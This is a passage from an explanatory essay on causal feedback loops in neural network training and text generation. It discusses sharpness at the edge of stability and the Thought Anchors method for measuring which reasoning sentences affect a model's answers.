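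Schmickl filled grids of 201 by 201 cells at random and ran them for 5,000 steps. From almost any starting density between 7 and 70 per cent, about 3 per cent of the cells were alive at the end. The models he derived from the rules failed to predict this figure, but curves he fitted to the results afterwards did well.

The surviving cells form small stable patterns, such as blocks of four, so assuming that living cells are always scattered at random gives wrong predictions. Under that assumption, the rules imply that a density of about 37 per cent would maintain itself and that a density of 3 per cent would fall to about 0.2 per cent in a single step, but neither happens.

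This shows that density alone is a poor summary. The cells still determine the outcome, and anyone who applies the rules cell by cell gets the right answer every time. In Carroll and Parola's terms, density has no dynamics of its own here, since two grids with the same density can have quite different futures. The weights at the edge of stability and the cells in the Game of Life both form feedback loops. Someone found the right averages for the weights, but nobody has shown which summary would work for the cells.

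### Is sharpness a cause or a summary?

The training program computes the next weights using only the current weights, the data and the learning rate, and never calculates the sharpness. This suggests that sharpness only summarises the weights, as the rabbit count summarises the rabbits.

Cohen and colleagues trained a network at a learning rate of 2/200 until its sharpness was about 200, then cut the rate to 2/300. The sharpness began to rise at once and stopped near the new threshold of 300. The cut did not immediately change the weights, but it changed the multiplier in the sharpest direction from −1 to about −0.33, so the swings died out. However, the experiment intervened on the threshold, not on the sharpness.

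Earlier, Jastrzębski and colleagues had trained networks while blocking all movement in the sharpest direction, and the sharpness rose further than usual. They concluded that movement in this direction causally influences the sharpness, which fits the later theory. The experiment tests only half of the loop, the effect of the swings on the sharpness.

Testing the other half would mean changing the sharpness and observing the effect on the swings. Nobody can change the sharpness without changing the weights, the data or the loss itself, so the intervention is fat-handed. Woodward's amended test allows this but requires that all the ways of producing a given sharpness have the same effect.

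The network with two weights shows that the answer depends on the effect. Its output is correct whenever *uv* = 1, and the sharpness at such a point is 2(*u*² + *v*²). The sharpness is therefore 8.5 whether *u* and *v* are 2 and 0.5 or 0.5 and 2. In both cases, small swings grow if the learning rate is above 2/8.5, or about 0.24, and die out if it is below, so the sharpness is enough to predict whether they grow at a given learning rate. But the swings mostly change *v* in the first case and *u* in the second, so predicting which weight will move more requires knowing the weights themselves.

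Sharpness is thus a good macro-variable for explaining why training becomes unstable, but a poor one for explaining what the network learns. Calling it a cause of the instability is reasonable, but it is not an extra force on the weights, because the gradient already contains everything that moves them.

### The loop in text generation

A language model usually picks each token partly at random and adds it to the text. The feedback runs through the text, because the model then uses the longer text as input to pick the next token.

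The text so far is a whole made of tokens, and it affects which token comes next, but that token is not yet part of it. Adding the token makes a longer text, which affects the token after that. Because no text affects its own tokens, this loop is even easier to unroll than the one in training.

The text is also a convenient place to intervene. In ordinary use, the weights and the text so far determine all the activations in the next pass, and anything the model worked out earlier can be recovered from the same weights and text. A researcher can therefore replace a sentence and recompute the activations, and the replacement will affect later text only through those activations.

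### Which sentences matter?

*Reasoning models* write out many steps before they answer. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) asked which of these steps make a difference. They studied a model with 14 billion weights and 48 layers on ten mathematics problems that it solved between a quarter and three-quarters of the time. For each problem, they took one correct and one incorrect solution. The solutions averaged about 144 sentences and 4,200 tokens, and each token requires its own forward pass. Tracing a cause through every layer of all these passes would be impractical, so they treated whole sentences as the units.

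An older method is to interrupt the model after each sentence and make it answer immediately. If the answers change after a sentence, that sentence seems important. But if the answer requires a calculation that the model always does near the end, its forced answers will be wrong until then, and a sentence that led it to plan the calculation will appear to have had no effect.

Bogdan and colleagues avoided this problem by letting the model finish:

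1. Keep the solution up to and including the chosen sentence, and generate 100 continuations.
2. Go back to the point just before the sentence, and generate 100 continuations from there.
3. From the second set, discard those that begin with a sentence of similar meaning.
4. Compare the final answers in the two sets.

For example, if 90 per cent of the answers are correct with the sentence and 50 per cent without it, the sentence has a large effect. The difference was measured with the same formula that Hoel uses to compare the effects of a state with the average.

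The two methods gave different results. With forced answers, sentences that carry out a calculation mattered most. With full continuations, the most important sentences were those that state a plan, express doubt or go back over an earlier step. Many calculations apparently follow from an earlier decision, so the model would have done them anyway. Both results can be correct because the methods measure different things.

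In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasoned that each of the five digits takes four binary digits, which gives 20. This is wrong because the first 6 is written as 110 in binary, without a leading zero. The model's chances of a correct answer fell from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rose sharply in sentence 13, when it decided to convert the number to decimal first. It then found that the number is 419,430, which has 19 binary digits. Forcing an answer right after sentence 13 did not reveal that sentence's importance, because the model had not yet done the calculation.

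### Limits of the sentence method

"Without the sentence" means "with whatever else the model would have written", which is an average over many alternatives. Some of these might help and others might do harm, as with the ways of raising total cholesterol, so a sentence can appear unimportant because its alternatives have opposite effects. Step 3 also removes alternatives with a similar meaning, so the method doesn't show whether a paraphrase would work as well. A paraphrase would have to work as well for the effect to be credited to the sentence's *meaning* rather than its wording.

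As with ablations, removing a sentence that states a plan can understate its effect, because the model may think of the same plan later. Suppose the model succeeds 90 per cent of the time with the plan and 30 per cent without it. If it thinks of the plan later in three-quarters of the continuations that lack the sentence, it will succeed in 75 per cent of all those continuations. The measured effect is then 15 percentage points instead of 60. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not fully deal with such overdetermination.

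Their findings also come from one kind of task. *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (2025) applies the idea to problems whose premises contradict common knowledge. With an ordinary prompt, most of the influential sentences recalled facts or expressed uncertainty. When the prompt asked the model to first acknowledge that the premises were counterfactual, sentences that planned or calculated mattered most. So which kinds of sentence matter depends partly on what the model has been asked to do.

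### From sentences to activations

Bogdan and colleagues examined the network's attention heads to connect sentences with what happens inside the network. Some heads concentrate on a few earlier sentences, and the researchers called these *receiver heads*. These heads attended most to sentences containing plans, expressions of doubt or checks of a result, and little to calculations. Ablating receiver heads reduced the model's accuracy more than ablating randomly chosen heads.

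Attention alone doesn't prove influence, so they also blocked all attention to one sentence at a time and measured how much the predictions for each later sentence changed. In the binary-digit problem, this connected the early answer of 20 to the later sentence noting the conflict with 19, and then to the sentence explaining the mistake.

Blocking attention and resampling agreed weakly in 19 of the 20 solutions. The average correlation between them was 0.20, rising to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. One reason is that blocking attention is meant to isolate the direct effect of one sentence on another, while resampling also includes effects that pass through the sentences in between. McGrath and colleagues found a similar gap between the direct and total effects of a layer. Blocking attention also puts the network in a state that never occurs in normal use, which may distort the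 results.

The answer can therefore have causes among both the sentences and the activations. Sentence 13 changed the answer by changing the text that later passes took as input, and the attention heads are part of how those passes process it. But the correlations are weak, so nobody can yet reliably work out from the heads which sentences mattered.

### What unrolling leaves over

Unrolling shows which events came first and removes the loops from the causal graph, but it makes the graph enormous. A network with a million weights that trains for 10,000 steps has ten billion weight values, one for each weight at each step, and nobody could learn much by reading a graph of that size. Cohen and colleagues made training easier to follow by finding a few averages that predict its path, and Bogdan and colleagues did the same for a long solution by grouping its tokens into sentences. In each case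 the hard part was choosing the summary and checking that it worked.

Dates also can't separate the sharpness at step 100 from the weights at step 100, or a sentence from its tokens. Kim's question of whether the sharpness is a cause *in addition to* the weights remains open.

The two loops can also join. Developers often train reasoning models by rewarding solutions that end in a correct answer and adjusting the weights to make such solutions more likely. A planning sentence can then affect the weights that will produce later planning sentences. This larger loop can be unrolled too, but explaining why a model learned to plan might require describing its sentences, weights and rewards together, which would be closer to Wimsatt's thicket than either loop alone. The experiments described here don't show whether the larger loop is a thicket, because Bogdan and colleagues studied a model after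 training, and the work on sharpness used data that the network had not generated.
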